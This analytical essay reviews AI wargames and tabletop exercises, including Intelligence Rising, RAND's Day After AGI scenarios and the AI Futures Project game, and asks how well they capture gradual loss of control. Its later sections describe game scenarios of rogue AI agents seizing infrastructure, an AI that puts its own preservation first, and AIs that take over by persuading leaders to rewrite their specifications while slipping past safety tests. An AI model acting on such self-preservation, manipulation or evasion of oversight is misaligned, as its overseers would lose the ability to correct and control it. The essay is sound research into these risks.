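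Stability starts at 7 out of 10. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it falling to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, about eight years into the scenario, which they attribute mainly to hostile acts between the United States and China and to unresolved "concerns". A concern is a harm that the designers attached in advance to a particular use of AI, and players can spend actions to reduce it. At that pace, stability would reach 0 between the fifth and seventh turns. A session lasts four to six turns of about half an hour each, so many games would end before then.

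The stability track suits Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risk well because that account ends in an open collapse, but it is a poor fit for Kulveit and Douglas's account of gradual disempowerment. A country whose people are prosperous, calm and no longer in charge of anything would presumably be quite stable. Under the published rules, the players could go through the whole process with the track at 7 and nobody would have lost.

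Concerns are limited in a similar way, because once a designer names a harm, a team can decide to fix it, which turns a slow process into a decision point. In the benefits office where the staff stopped reading the model's drafts, nobody would have reported a harm for a designer to name.

| Slow process | Where it enters the published rules |
|---|---|
| Economic delegation | AI products, the concerns attached to them, and unemployment as an influence on elections |
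| Cultural drift | Mainly deliberate acts, such as automated propaganda, which gives a team a point of soft power |
| Bureaucratic inertia | Extra checks when the United States tries to nationalise a company |
| Public opinion | An American election every second turn, and indirectly the stability track |

The most interesting of these rules covers the election. The facilitator rolls dice to decide it, adjusting the odds for the economy, foreign interference and any unrest over unemployment. A president can therefore lose office because of a slow process, and the American team may have to change course in the following turn. But the rule also assumes that an election always decides which party's president directs American policy, however much of the economy AI has taken over. That assumption is disputed. Kulveit and Douglas worry that voters would keep the ballot but lose most of the influence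 that used to come with it.

The facilitators report that AI became the deciding issue in an American election in only a few games, and only near the end. They take this as a sign that populations, like governments, are slow to adapt. But no player represents the population, so what voters care about depends on the facilitator and the dice. The result therefore shows how three well-informed people expect the American public to behave.

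### Governments that react late

One of the main findings is that government teams fall behind. They respond to the last generation of AI while the companies work on the next, stability drops, and the policies they do adopt soon lose relevance. A reader might take this as evidence about real governments.

Much of it comes from the rules. The designers say they built the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns for the states to deal with, unless governments act early on regulation or foresight. According to the slides, companies must also assign all their researchers to a project every turn. They can put researchers on safety but can't leave them idle, so the technology keeps advancing while governments divide two actions among everything else they want to do.

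The players decided how governments used those actions. Teams struggled to think of inventive regulations and usually showed little awareness that early choices would limit later ones. Sometimes a government took strong action on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals. The most telling example for the gradual account is that some government players kept working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons even when companies were pursuing large-scale automation of employment. The rules allowed these players to respond to economic delegation, and they could see the companies doing it.

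That is weaker evidence than it seems that people overlook slow change even when a game includes it, because few of the players had any experience of government. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38, and half of those were university courses, training courses or student groups. The rest included think tanks and charities, AI companies, academics and two insurers. No category covers government departments, though some may be among the three games listed as "other". Finance ministry officials would probably have noticed the unemployment figures, if only because unemployment reduces tax revenue.

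The facilitators draw conclusions about China from an even narrower group. They found the Chinese side steadier than the American one, more diligent about safety, and generally better at coordinating its own efforts. The rules help to produce this result, since the American team faces an election every four years and the published mechanics include no equivalent for China. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator adds a check for opposition in Congress or lawsuits from the company, while China can usually take over Tencent easily. Most players were from Europe and the United States. The facilitators report that many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles, and that even American citizens found it hard to switch between a Democratic and a Republican president.

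### Races, theft and the last roll of the dice

Companies spend the early turns recruiting researchers and telling both governments how important safety is, while governments spy on everyone. In the middle of the game, the American companies may join a public-private partnership. The late turns look much the same from one game to another. One side comes close to radically transformative AI, and the other steals the research or attacks. The facilitators describe theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets as one of the most common events in all the games. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons.

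Several rules push play in this direction. A team wins by safely developing a transformative technology, or by keeping one of its four powers at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. A trailing team therefore has good reason to stop the leader, and it can use secret actions to do so. The facilitators call the game implicitly zero-sum. Teams also have much less reason to keep their promises in the last turn.

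The final result usually depends on one more piece of arithmetic. When a team deploys a transformative system, the facilitator rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, with better odds if the players have done more safety research. Often several teams deploy on the last turn and each rolls separately. If any of the systems is unsafe, the story ends badly. Suppose that each system has a 75% chance of being safe. With one system the world has a 75% chance of a good ending. With two it has

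$$0.75^2 \approx 56\%$$

and with three, 42%. A race would make disaster more likely under this rule even if the racing teams were as careful as everyone else. A slower process has no comparable moment. Ten years of changes in work and government end in one roll that takes little account of them.

But the players also made real choices. The Chinese government and the Chinese company began as separate teams with separate aims, but their players, without being told to, spent most of their turns at the same table planning joint actions. In the few games where the powers agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it was complying. Being asked prompted players to consider cheating, and verification measures agreed earlier made cheating harder, but the players still had to choose. Usually at least one team with a large research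 programme defected.

The best-known result is that no team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the team with the finished system the option of waiting. This is striking because so many players came from circles concerned about AI safety. But the rules made waiting unattractive. A team that waited gave up the prize, left its rivals free to deploy, and had few turns left to benefit from its caution.

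Players were more willing to stop earlier in the game, and could sometimes hold back from a danger that was still a few turns away when no one was about to win. The facilitators list pausing before the top of the technology tree among the actions that frequently led to better outcomes, though they think such caution may be less realistic. These results are mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to deal with a slow problem before it becomes urgent. However, players who agree to a pause know exactly which technology they are worried about, and they would not know this with gradual loss of control.

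Running the games made the facilitators much more worried that a race could lead to direct military conflict, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory so long as an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Some of this is reasonable learning about how people bargain under pressure. But the facilitators also wrote the rules that reward that pressure, and they acknowledge that in both roles they steer the story "explicitly and implicitly". It is also unclear how much we can conclude from 43 games of the same design.

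### The company that grew too rich

Players often resisted the storyline in which a single company became so wealthy that it could "capture the future" through its strategic advantage. The same games included invasions, sabotage and state takeovers of companies, but the facilitators don't report comparable trouble getting players to believe in those.

The rules allowed this outcome. Budget is one of the four powers, so a company with a large enough lead in money could win without stealing anything or building a transformative system. This outcome is the closest the reported games come to a loss of control through ordinary commerce, in which a company sells useful products, invests the profits and after some years has more influence than the governments meant to regulate it.

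Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss the objections under the heading of common misconceptions, but allow that players may have been realistic about markets. Governments can tax, break up or nationalise a company, and competitors copy its products. Another possible explanation is that people struggle to imagine extreme outcomes unlike anything they have experienced. The facilitators point to the East India Company, which began as a trading venture and came to rule much of India in the eighteenth century. The comparison only partly supports them, because the company had its own army and won much of its territory in battle.

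This storyline also differs from gradual disempowerment because the company's owners and managers would be extremely powerful. That is closer to the concentration of power that Davidson considers much more likely. Still, facilitators seem to need to defend a story in which nobody does anything dramatic more than one with a naval blockade. A facilitator with half an hour for the round may well decide the argument with players isn't worth the time.

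### A timeline the designers thought too fast

The designers admitted in 2020 that their focus on powerful actors neglected systemic drivers. They added that role-play can represent such perspectives when done well, and named them as a direction for expansion. In the later account they defend using a small number of actors, but also say that a full-scale wargame with many more would probably be wise when resources allow. Such games take days to play and months or longer to prepare.

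The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. In 2020 they gave practical reasons for this, such as keeping the politics recognisable. They now say they also wanted players to leave thinking that AI might advance faster than they had assumed. At the time, the designers did not intend to persuade anyone that the game's pace was accurate.

Real progress then proved closer to the fast timeline than to their estimates, "to our chagrin", as they put it. They also point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both experts and professional forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks by 2024 and 2025. These results are a strong reply to anyone who dismissed the game because of its pace. Its designers were right to be bold about the speed of the technology, though they had not specifically foreseen a product like ChatGPT and had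 cast large firms as the leaders when small start-ups were producing much of the most innovative work.

Even if the game's technology tree gets the speed of AI progress right, the game may still represent slow change in organisations poorly. As Christiano pointed out, fast progress leaves society less time to hand over its work before a crisis, but better systems also give a supermarket chain more reason to delegate. The game's timeline covers what AI can do, and organisations can take far longer to use it. The designers themselves note that spreadsheets existed in the early 1980s, but engineers needed decades to add the features behind many of today's productivity gains.

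### Later versions and the players' own views

The design has kept changing. In 2023 the team added a policy tree, which sets out measures for governing advanced AI much as the technology tree sets out research. This might help government players who can't think of effective regulations, but the 43-game record excludes every game that used it. The team also added a separate mechanism for computing power after a participant asked for one. By March 2025, when Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* appeared, the companies in the game could include OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work". A full session still took four to five hours, and an abbreviated one about three.

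In 2020 the designers said they were exploring games about less dramatic changes, with more detail on the short and medium term. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now owns *Intelligence Rising*, has since worked on a game closer to that. At a session listed in SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*, it joined Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to present *Science 2030*, a role-playing simulation of the next five years of AI in scientific research. The organisers promised to examine friction between different timelines, incentives and priorities. A laboratory that adopts AI one task at a time would fit naturally into such a game, but the organisers also promised "breakthrough opportunities", which may leave less room for routine work.

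The largest gap in the evidence is about how the game affects players. The facilitators believe it can greatly change what people think about AI, by making a transformed world feel possible and by showing how other teams can defeat a good plan. These are impressions from conversations during and just after play. CSER describes surveys before and after the exercise and says publications will follow "shortly". *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) also mentions further papers to come, and the 43-game account says a separate study will use surveys and interviews.

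The team does not seem to have published that study yet. It could test how the game changes players' beliefs, which the facilitators' memories can't. CSER says one purpose of the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, so a rise in concern afterwards would show that the game had worked as intended. A more useful survey would ask players, before and after the game, how they think people would lose control of AI if it happened. If four hours of theft and bargaining made a sudden takeover seem more likely and a slow decline less likely, the game would have changed players' beliefs about slow decline while barely showing it to them.

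## RAND's exercises on sudden AI crises

*Intelligence Rising* simulates a decade or more in an afternoon. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, runs shorter exercises that put players in the middle of a single emergency. It calls them "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to roughly 13 people per two-hour run. The RAND centre responsible for the series puts the number of simulations in the hundreds in a short description titled *"Day After" AGI Games*.

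RAND openly designed the series around sudden change, but several of the scenarios also depend on slow processes, such as a country's growing reliance on networked machines, a government's ties to an AI company, or the loss of jobs. The reports on these exercises show what happens to such processes when players encounter them during a crisis.

### Two hours of advice to the president

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard design. RAND uses that title for all its after-action reports on these exercises and adds the name of the scenario. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Players don't have to prepare. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and they discuss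 courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, then recommend one to the president. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. The facilitator then asks them what they now think of their first advice.

Each scenario must be both an acute crisis for American national or economic security and a signpost on the way to transformative AI. A slow process can't meet the first condition until it causes an emergency.

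RAND took the format from its older "Day After" exercises. According to *Strategic Information Warfare*, a RAND report, RAND had used those exercises to study nuclear proliferation before applying them to attacks on information systems. Ten years of small delegations to AI would have no obvious "day after", unlike a nuclear test or a cyberattack.

RAND sets its AI scenarios 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario specifies otherwise, players assume that technology and world politics are much as they are today. In the invented country where AI starts out making 10% of decisions, its share would reach between 17% and 21% over that time, but players would still assume it was about 10%. With this assumption, players don't have to spend half the session learning about an unfamiliar world. Smith and colleagues also wanted to explore crises that could come soon because AI is improving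 so quickly.

The format also avoids a difficulty that affected *Intelligence Rising*, because RAND's designers write the second turn in advance and the facilitator doesn't have to decide what the players' advice achieved. But no group can prevent the second turn, however good its advice, so the exercises can't show how often officials would succeed.

A script of this kind could suit slow change fairly well. A designer could set the second turn ten years after the first, as Parson left fifteen years between his two climate conferences, and brief the players on what had changed. Two hours would probably be enough. RAND's requirement for an acute crisis rules this out more than the length of the session does.

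### Why RAND rehearses crises

Smith and colleagues give a reasonable case for that requirement. They doubt that the American government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because people disagree about what would count as AGI and its effects, though possibly very large, are hard to specify. They think policy is more likely to develop in response to crises and incidents, though others could dispute that political forecast. Officials can still prepare by working out what they would need to know, which tools they would want and what plans they should have ready.

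Girven describes the aim of the exercises as preparedness rather than prediction. On that view, it would be a mistake to read the scenarios as a sample of likely futures.

RAND's exercises are short for the same reason. Nobody knows which expertise will matter, so RAND wants to hear from many kinds of people, and busy officials are more likely to give up two hours than three days. Smith and colleagues also cite Parson's idea that games help when researchers don't yet know how the parts of a problem fit together.

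But a government that wants to be prepared still has to choose which dangers to prepare for. If it rehearses only emergencies, it will mostly learn about gaps in its ability to handle them.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. When the scenario begins, someone has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

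The players' advice depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If they suspected China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so the players asked for ways to identify the attacker quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense in every case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications.

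The second turn takes place about a week later. The players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. These agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing already in place. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications that any coordinated response would rely on.

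Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible by this point, and that the United States would have to build its defences beforehand. The exercise is close to Christiano's "bang", in which automated systems fail together in a society that has come to depend on them. The attack does so much damage because, by the first briefing, Americans have already connected their vehicles, water and electricity to systems the agents can control.

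In some runs, the facilitator asks the group to backcast, or reason backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done earlier. This part of the format is the best suited to slow change, because it takes players back to the years when people were still deciding what to automate. Two groups used backcasting to discuss shutdown switches, asking whether so many companies could build them into so many products and how the switches would affect security and civil rights.

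A shutdown switch is still a tool for a crisis. It leaves the country just as dependent on its machines, and someone has to recognise when to use it. The players also saw that shutting down infrastructure could itself be catastrophic for the public. The gradual account describes the same lock-in, but in the exercises the players discover it only when they want to turn something off.

### Three questions and a long list of requests

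Dedicated notetakers at every session record the issues players are trying to understand, the capabilities they wish they had, and the "playbooks", or prepared response plans, they would need. They also note needs that the discussion only implies. RAND analysts then review the notes. For Robot Insurgency, they identified seven issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks.

This method is useful to officials deciding what to fund, but it also turns nearly every worry into something a government could buy or draft. For example, two groups discussed how the public would react to the attack. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. Their disagreement led to a request for better tracking of the public mood and a plan for public messaging. Public opinion, one of the four slow processes,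 thus came up as something to manage during the emergency. The economy came up in a similar way, when players asked about the side effects of their emergency measures.

The scenario prompted some of the requests. In RAND's summary of the first turn, the government is already considering shutting down digital systems, and the players later asked for a more selective way to do it. Requests also used up no resources, so the players could ask for seven capabilities without choosing between them, unlike teams in *Intelligence Rising*.

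The four runs had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Junior analysts filled nine of the 12 seats in one run, while another consisted entirely of current and former officials. But all four groups wanted a way to shut down vulnerable systems, so that finding, at least, doesn't seem to depend on who took part.

Smith and colleagues proposed further runs in which players already have some of what earlier groups requested, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. These runs would be a better test because players could find that a requested tool didn't help.

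### A Chinese programme, a virus and a national champion

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the Two Moonshots scenario, in which nobody attacks anything, after six runs. American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

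The players had to judge whether either claim was credible, and how much it would matter if China got there first. Those who saw a large advantage in being first wanted an aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

The scenario thus includes bureaucratic inertia, but mainly as an obstacle rather than as something that slows delegation. The players also suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified government data. Kulveit and Douglas would want to know how much the government depended on those laboratories five years later, but the exercise ends long before that.

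The Viral Uplift scenario is more like Robot Insurgency. Someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants. The players disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changed biological threats or only made existing ones worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or target the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

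Players in all three scenarios mainly wanted to learn sooner what was happening. Some of the information they asked for would also help with slow change. For instance, a government needs to know which machines the country uses, and where, before it can shut down selected ones. Anyone trying to measure economic delegation would want much the same information.

Three exercises in Europe came closer to representing a slow problem. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used the same two-turn method with groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' own government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn,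 an equally capable model appears with few safeguards. Its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the government can't control it by putting pressure on one company.

The officials spent part of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a worse version of an ordinary problem. Afterwards they wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for declaring a crisis. These senior officials knew they were in a crisis exercise, and in the scenario criminals were openly attacking their country. Officials with no such prompt would presumably find it even harder to say when delegating work to AI had become an emergency.

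Thresholds might help there as well. For example, a government could decide now to hold a review once AI makes a quarter of the decisions on benefits. But it would have to choose the right quantity and keep measuring it, and the most important changes may be ones nobody thought to measure.

The officials' problem with FlowGPT's developer was also closer to the gradual account than anything in Robot Insurgency was. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of government and harming a strategic asset. The government also had no reliable way to check the model's risks, so it depended on what the developer chose to tell it. The officials had to make decisions while already in the kind of relationship that worries Kulveit and Douglas. The designers wrote that relationship into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that it will arise. It does suggest that a short crisis exercise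 can make players experience the effects of a slow process, even if they don't see the process itself.

### When the crisis is economic

RAND has also run many exercises about jobs and the economy. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". That is more runs than the reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift cover combined, so anyone who knows the series only through Robot Insurgency will underestimate how much of it concerns the economy.

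| Scenario | What confronts the players | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | A deadly cyberattack, later traced to AI agents | 4 |
| Two Moonshots | A Chinese AGI programme, then an American company's claim to have reached AGI | 6 |
| Viral Uplift | The accidental release of an AI-generated virus | 10 |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | Severe economic disruption from advanced AI | 26 in total |

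Girven names one more scenario, Cyber Surprise. Of the situations in the table, only economic disruption could easily build up without a triggering event. A supermarket chain that automates one task after another could eliminate thousands of jobs without announcing a large round of redundancies.

The games seem to concentrate on a faster version of the gradual account. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly, and Sytsma's group conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has. They describe a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse, and want people to understand what preparations are needed "before such an event". The games cover the same subjects as the gradual account, including workers' loss of bargaining power and the concentration of power in a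 few hands, but treat them mainly as the cause of a crisis, with the same emphasis on issues, capabilities and playbooks as in Robot Insurgency.

The difference affects what counts as a solution. If millions of Americans lost their jobs within two years and Washington responded with payments generous enough to calm everyone, the economic crisis would be over, and the players could fairly count that as a success. But those millions would now live on money from a state that no longer needed their work or taxes, which is roughly where Kulveit and Douglas's worry begins. A collapse of legitimacy would at least alert people to the problem, but in the gradual account the problem can develop without one.

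Davidson would probably reply that people as a group had kept control, however unequal the result. A game could explore the disagreement by adding a turn set ten years after the payments began, in which the government wants to cut them and the recipients try to stop it.

RAND's work with business and civil society has also produced advice that doesn't depend on a crisis. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combine observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and published research. They note that most of AI's effects will appear in places the state doesn't directly control. Smaller companies that use AI could start by making an executive responsible for it, listing where they use it, and making sure people can override it in important decisions. Insurers, investors and large customers could reward developers for managing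 risks well. Employers and unions could plan for changes in the workforce and pay for retraining.

These measures are routine for the organisations that would do the delegating, and they don't need a president's approval. Cibralic and colleagues also drew on interviews and published research, so it is hard to know how much the exercises contributed. Still, asking what an insurer or a union can do leads more naturally to such measures than asking what the president should do by tonight.

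It is less certain whether companies would keep these steps up. Cibralic and colleagues looked for steps that are feasible under present laws and market conditions, which Kulveit and Douglas expect to push people out of decisions. A bank that has a person check each loan may need an insurer or a regulator to hold its competitors to the same standard. Cibralic and colleagues distinguish between a minimum that each organisation can adopt alone and further steps that require coordination. If Kulveit and Douglas are right about competition, the coordinated steps matter more, because a company acting alone would have a strong incentive to drop even the minimum.

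## Players' accounts of other AI games

RAND's reports draw on notes from several runs of each scenario. For most other AI games, the only public record is what a player chose to write afterwards. These accounts can be detailed, explaining, for example, why Brazil refused to support China in the game. But there are few of them, and the writers are self-selected, since players who found a game dull or confusing have little reason to write about it. A player also sees only part of the game, and may never learn what another team did in secret or why the facilitator ruled as they did.

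The War on the Rocks article *When the world's at stake* argues that much of the value of a wargame run only once or twice lies in how and why the players reach their decisions. By that standard, a player's account is good evidence of how people reasoned at the table but poor evidence of how often games end a certain way. A single game can still refute the claim that the format never shows a certain kind of change, and one run of the AI Futures Project's exercise comes close to doing so.

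### Starting in April 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit best known for the written scenario *AI 2027*, has run an exercise on the development of AGI more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. Past players have included researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

Play begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The group start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before then, but that governments will consider extreme moves afterwards. This is a sensible place to begin a game about decisions, though it means that players cannot change whatever companies and ministries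 have already handed over to AI.

Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. In others, governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. This ending is the least dramatic and results from government inaction, but it takes months rather than decades. Since the company's leaders could hold the power themselves, it may be closer to the extreme concentration of power that worries Davidson.

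In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), AI researcher Steven Adler describes a run with about a dozen players in which each 30-minute round stood for a few months. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, an invitation to a session in Munich, Parzival planned ten-minute turns that each stood for one month. At that rate, two years would take four hours of play without a break. In the first two years of the invented country, no one-month turn would add more than about one percentage point to AI's share of decisions, and the players would probably have a stolen model or a cyberattack to deal with in the same ten minutes.

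The players acting as the American president and his chief of staff sat across from Adler, and the man on his left played the entire AI safety ecosystem. The real ecosystem consists of charities, university groups, company teams and funders, which disagree about goals and need time to agree on anything, whereas one player can decide for all of them at once. The Munich roles were mostly well-known people and organisations, such as Sam Altman, Xi Jinping and the *New York Times*, but they also included a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem", a crowd of AI programs that different people run for different purposes. This is about as close to a slow process as a role can get, but when a single player with a plan controls the crowd, it behaves like one more actor.

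Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. Because this roll came at the start, rather than at the end like the safety roll in *Intelligence Rising*, the other players had time to notice and respond. In both games, a lot depends on whether the AI turns out well. Kulveit and Douglas argue that a good result might not be enough, because well-behaved AI systems can also make people unnecessary. To explore that, players would have to continue for about ten in-game years after a lucky roll, but most runs end when superintelligence arrives.

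In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant recalls a game in Washington based on the same scenario. The AI went rogue openly, and the players shut down AI all over the world, unplugging every server. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would outmanoeuvre everyone. They concluded that they had lost, but they did not play out the defeat.

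The participant thinks they made things worse by unplugging every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. The participant mentions no other drawback of the shutdown, such as the harm to the public RAND's players feared when they considered switching off infrastructure.

### An adviser for everyone who matters

Another run, which used a variant called "Optimal China", is the best counterexample to the argument that the format hides quiet losses of control. In this variant, China's leaders are highly competent and very worried about AI, and they consider both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players, who represented the AI companies, the safety community and Europe, among others, acted more or less as they expected their real counterparts to act. The game began about nine months before superintelligence.

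The AIs won easily. A player who described the game afterwards concluded that AI systems can effectively take over by persuasion early, when they are very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman at it. Past a certain level of capability, every strategically important person needs an AI adviser, presumably because their rivals have one. The AIs then used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

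Persuasion could make even a fairly obedient AI dangerous. Suppose an AI follows its specification, the document where its developer sets out how it should behave, and lets people correct it. If it influences the people who write the specification, they may rewrite it to reflect the AI's own values, and then its obedience no longer protects them. The American companies' safety tests missed this problem in the game. They mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway because it wanted power only within some ethical limits.

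A tabletop exercise can show people losing control by taking advice willingly and for good reasons, even though it is structured around turns and roles. The game also had dramatic events, including missile strikes that destroyed much of the world's computing power, but the players were not limited to coups and cyberattacks.

The game still differs considerably from the gradual account. Its persuader was a power-seeking AI, played by a person trying to achieve the AI's goals. Kulveit and Douglas's account doesn't require such an AI, whereas Christiano's "bang" does. The AI also persuaded a small number of leaders over a few months, which a game can show because players represent most of those leaders. The players could not have acted out a population getting used to talking to machines over ten years.

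The result also bears on Davidson's argument that leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn in time that they were about to lose power. It doesn't refute him, because he assumes that developers have solved alignment, and in this game they had not. But it suggests how much his argument depends on that assumption, since leaders would have the same advisers even if the developers had failed.

The player who reported this wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises. A human player can't demonstrate superhuman persuasion, so either the facilitator has to rule that the AI's advice worked or the other players have to act as if it did. Players can therefore explore what would follow from very persuasive AI, but they can't test whether AI will be that persuasive. The player still thought future systems might follow their specifications and also be highly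 persuasive, and so favoured designing them to avoid undue influence over their users.

The same player had earlier taken part in a variant called "Plan A", in which a competent and worried American government leads an international agreement to pause AI. The humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even a trading partner like Brazil was afraid to support it against the Americans. In "Optimal China", China wanted a pause but had much less leverage, because the United States had more computing power and international influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively, although the late start left it little time. Two games can't show how much of the difference came from the players, but the organisers created a large part of it by choosing which government would be sensible.

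### Millions of AIs, a few of them in play

Readers of the account argued about how much the exercise simplifies AI systems. One expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because much of what an AI pursues comes from its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or user gives it. Copies of the same model can therefore have quite different goals. This reader considered one to four AIs with different prompts a drastic simplification.

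A player in the game replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which all had essentially the same prompt, made up 20% of all AIs at the start and a little over half at one point. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The player therefore considered a handful of factions and some minor troublemakers a reasonable first approximation. Another player said that the general public had the best models during one phase of the game, and that the public's AIs hadn't changed the outcome much.

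This is a fair defence for a struggle over who rules the world, but it works less well for slow change, because small AIs would set a supermarket's prices or draft a benefits office's rulings. None of them has much computing power or access to a president, and their effect on society depends on how many organisations use them. The 90% figure also describes a world that the game's organisers and players created, so it can't show that small AIs would matter little in the real one.

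Facilitators have to simplify partly because they are short of time. Another player, who had spent more than six hours in an AI Futures game, wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies and felt that the outcome depended too much on how quickly the game master could make ad hoc calls. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, has a game in which an AI makes these calls. Five teams each submit one to three actions for a six-month round, and the AI processes them together, updates the world and narrates the result.

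An AI referee could keep track of more companies and households than a tired person can, but it would still need assumptions about how fast offices adopt AI and whether people object. Contrary Research's sample actions also suggest what players would pay attention to. The example under "Public" is leaking safety concerns to the *Washington Post* to bring about regulation, which treats the public as an audience for a team's move.

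### The Endgame and the people with nothing to do

D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame* gave the public a team. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who attended an early test in Berkeley, describes a game with about 40 players and three rounds. The teams, of three people each, included OpenAI, the American government, "Capital", "The AI" and "The Public". Only a team's imagination, its character's motives and the game master's discretion limited what it could do. A company could simply declare that it was releasing a new model, and China could declare a cyberattack. The United States and China went to war early on.

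The Public spent two rounds grumbling and being anxious. In the third round, its three players launched what the designer describes as "some sort of coup of the US government", and the game ended with the coup unresolved.

For two rounds, the three players on the Public team may have been fairly realistic. Much of public opinion is grumbling, and in a real country it lowers a president's approval and drives customers away. As far as the account shows, grumbling had no effect on anyone in the game. If the game master had reduced the government's strength or the companies' income each time the Public complained, the team would have mattered from the first round. A team that wants to affect the game in its final round, under rules that let it declare almost anything, has an obvious reason to try something enormous.

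The designer blames the structure of the game, which had investors, governments, companies and the public take the same kinds of action in the same amount of time. A public that gets one move per round, as a government does, will tend to behave like a small government. The designer found the public the hardest part of the game to model and was tempted to replace it with individual leaders from labour, human rights and anti-AI movements.

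Phoenix's game originally included the European Union, but he reportedly dropped the role because its players had little to do. This is reasonable for an organiser who doesn't want to bore guests. But if organisers keep doing it, only roles with a visible choice to make in every round will survive. An institution that takes three years to write a regulation has nothing to announce most of the time, even if the regulation eventually matters a great deal.

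The designer's plans for a new version show the same pressure before anyone has played it. The designer considers the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, "vital", but thought it might be dull to play because it would only want to build chips, perhaps expand abroad and avoid getting blown up. The designer therefore considered leaving it to the organisers. Important actors can evidently end up without a player, and those that run a steady process everyone relies on are especially likely to. The designer also disliked the idea of a game with no way to win, which seemed more scientific but less satisfying for the players.

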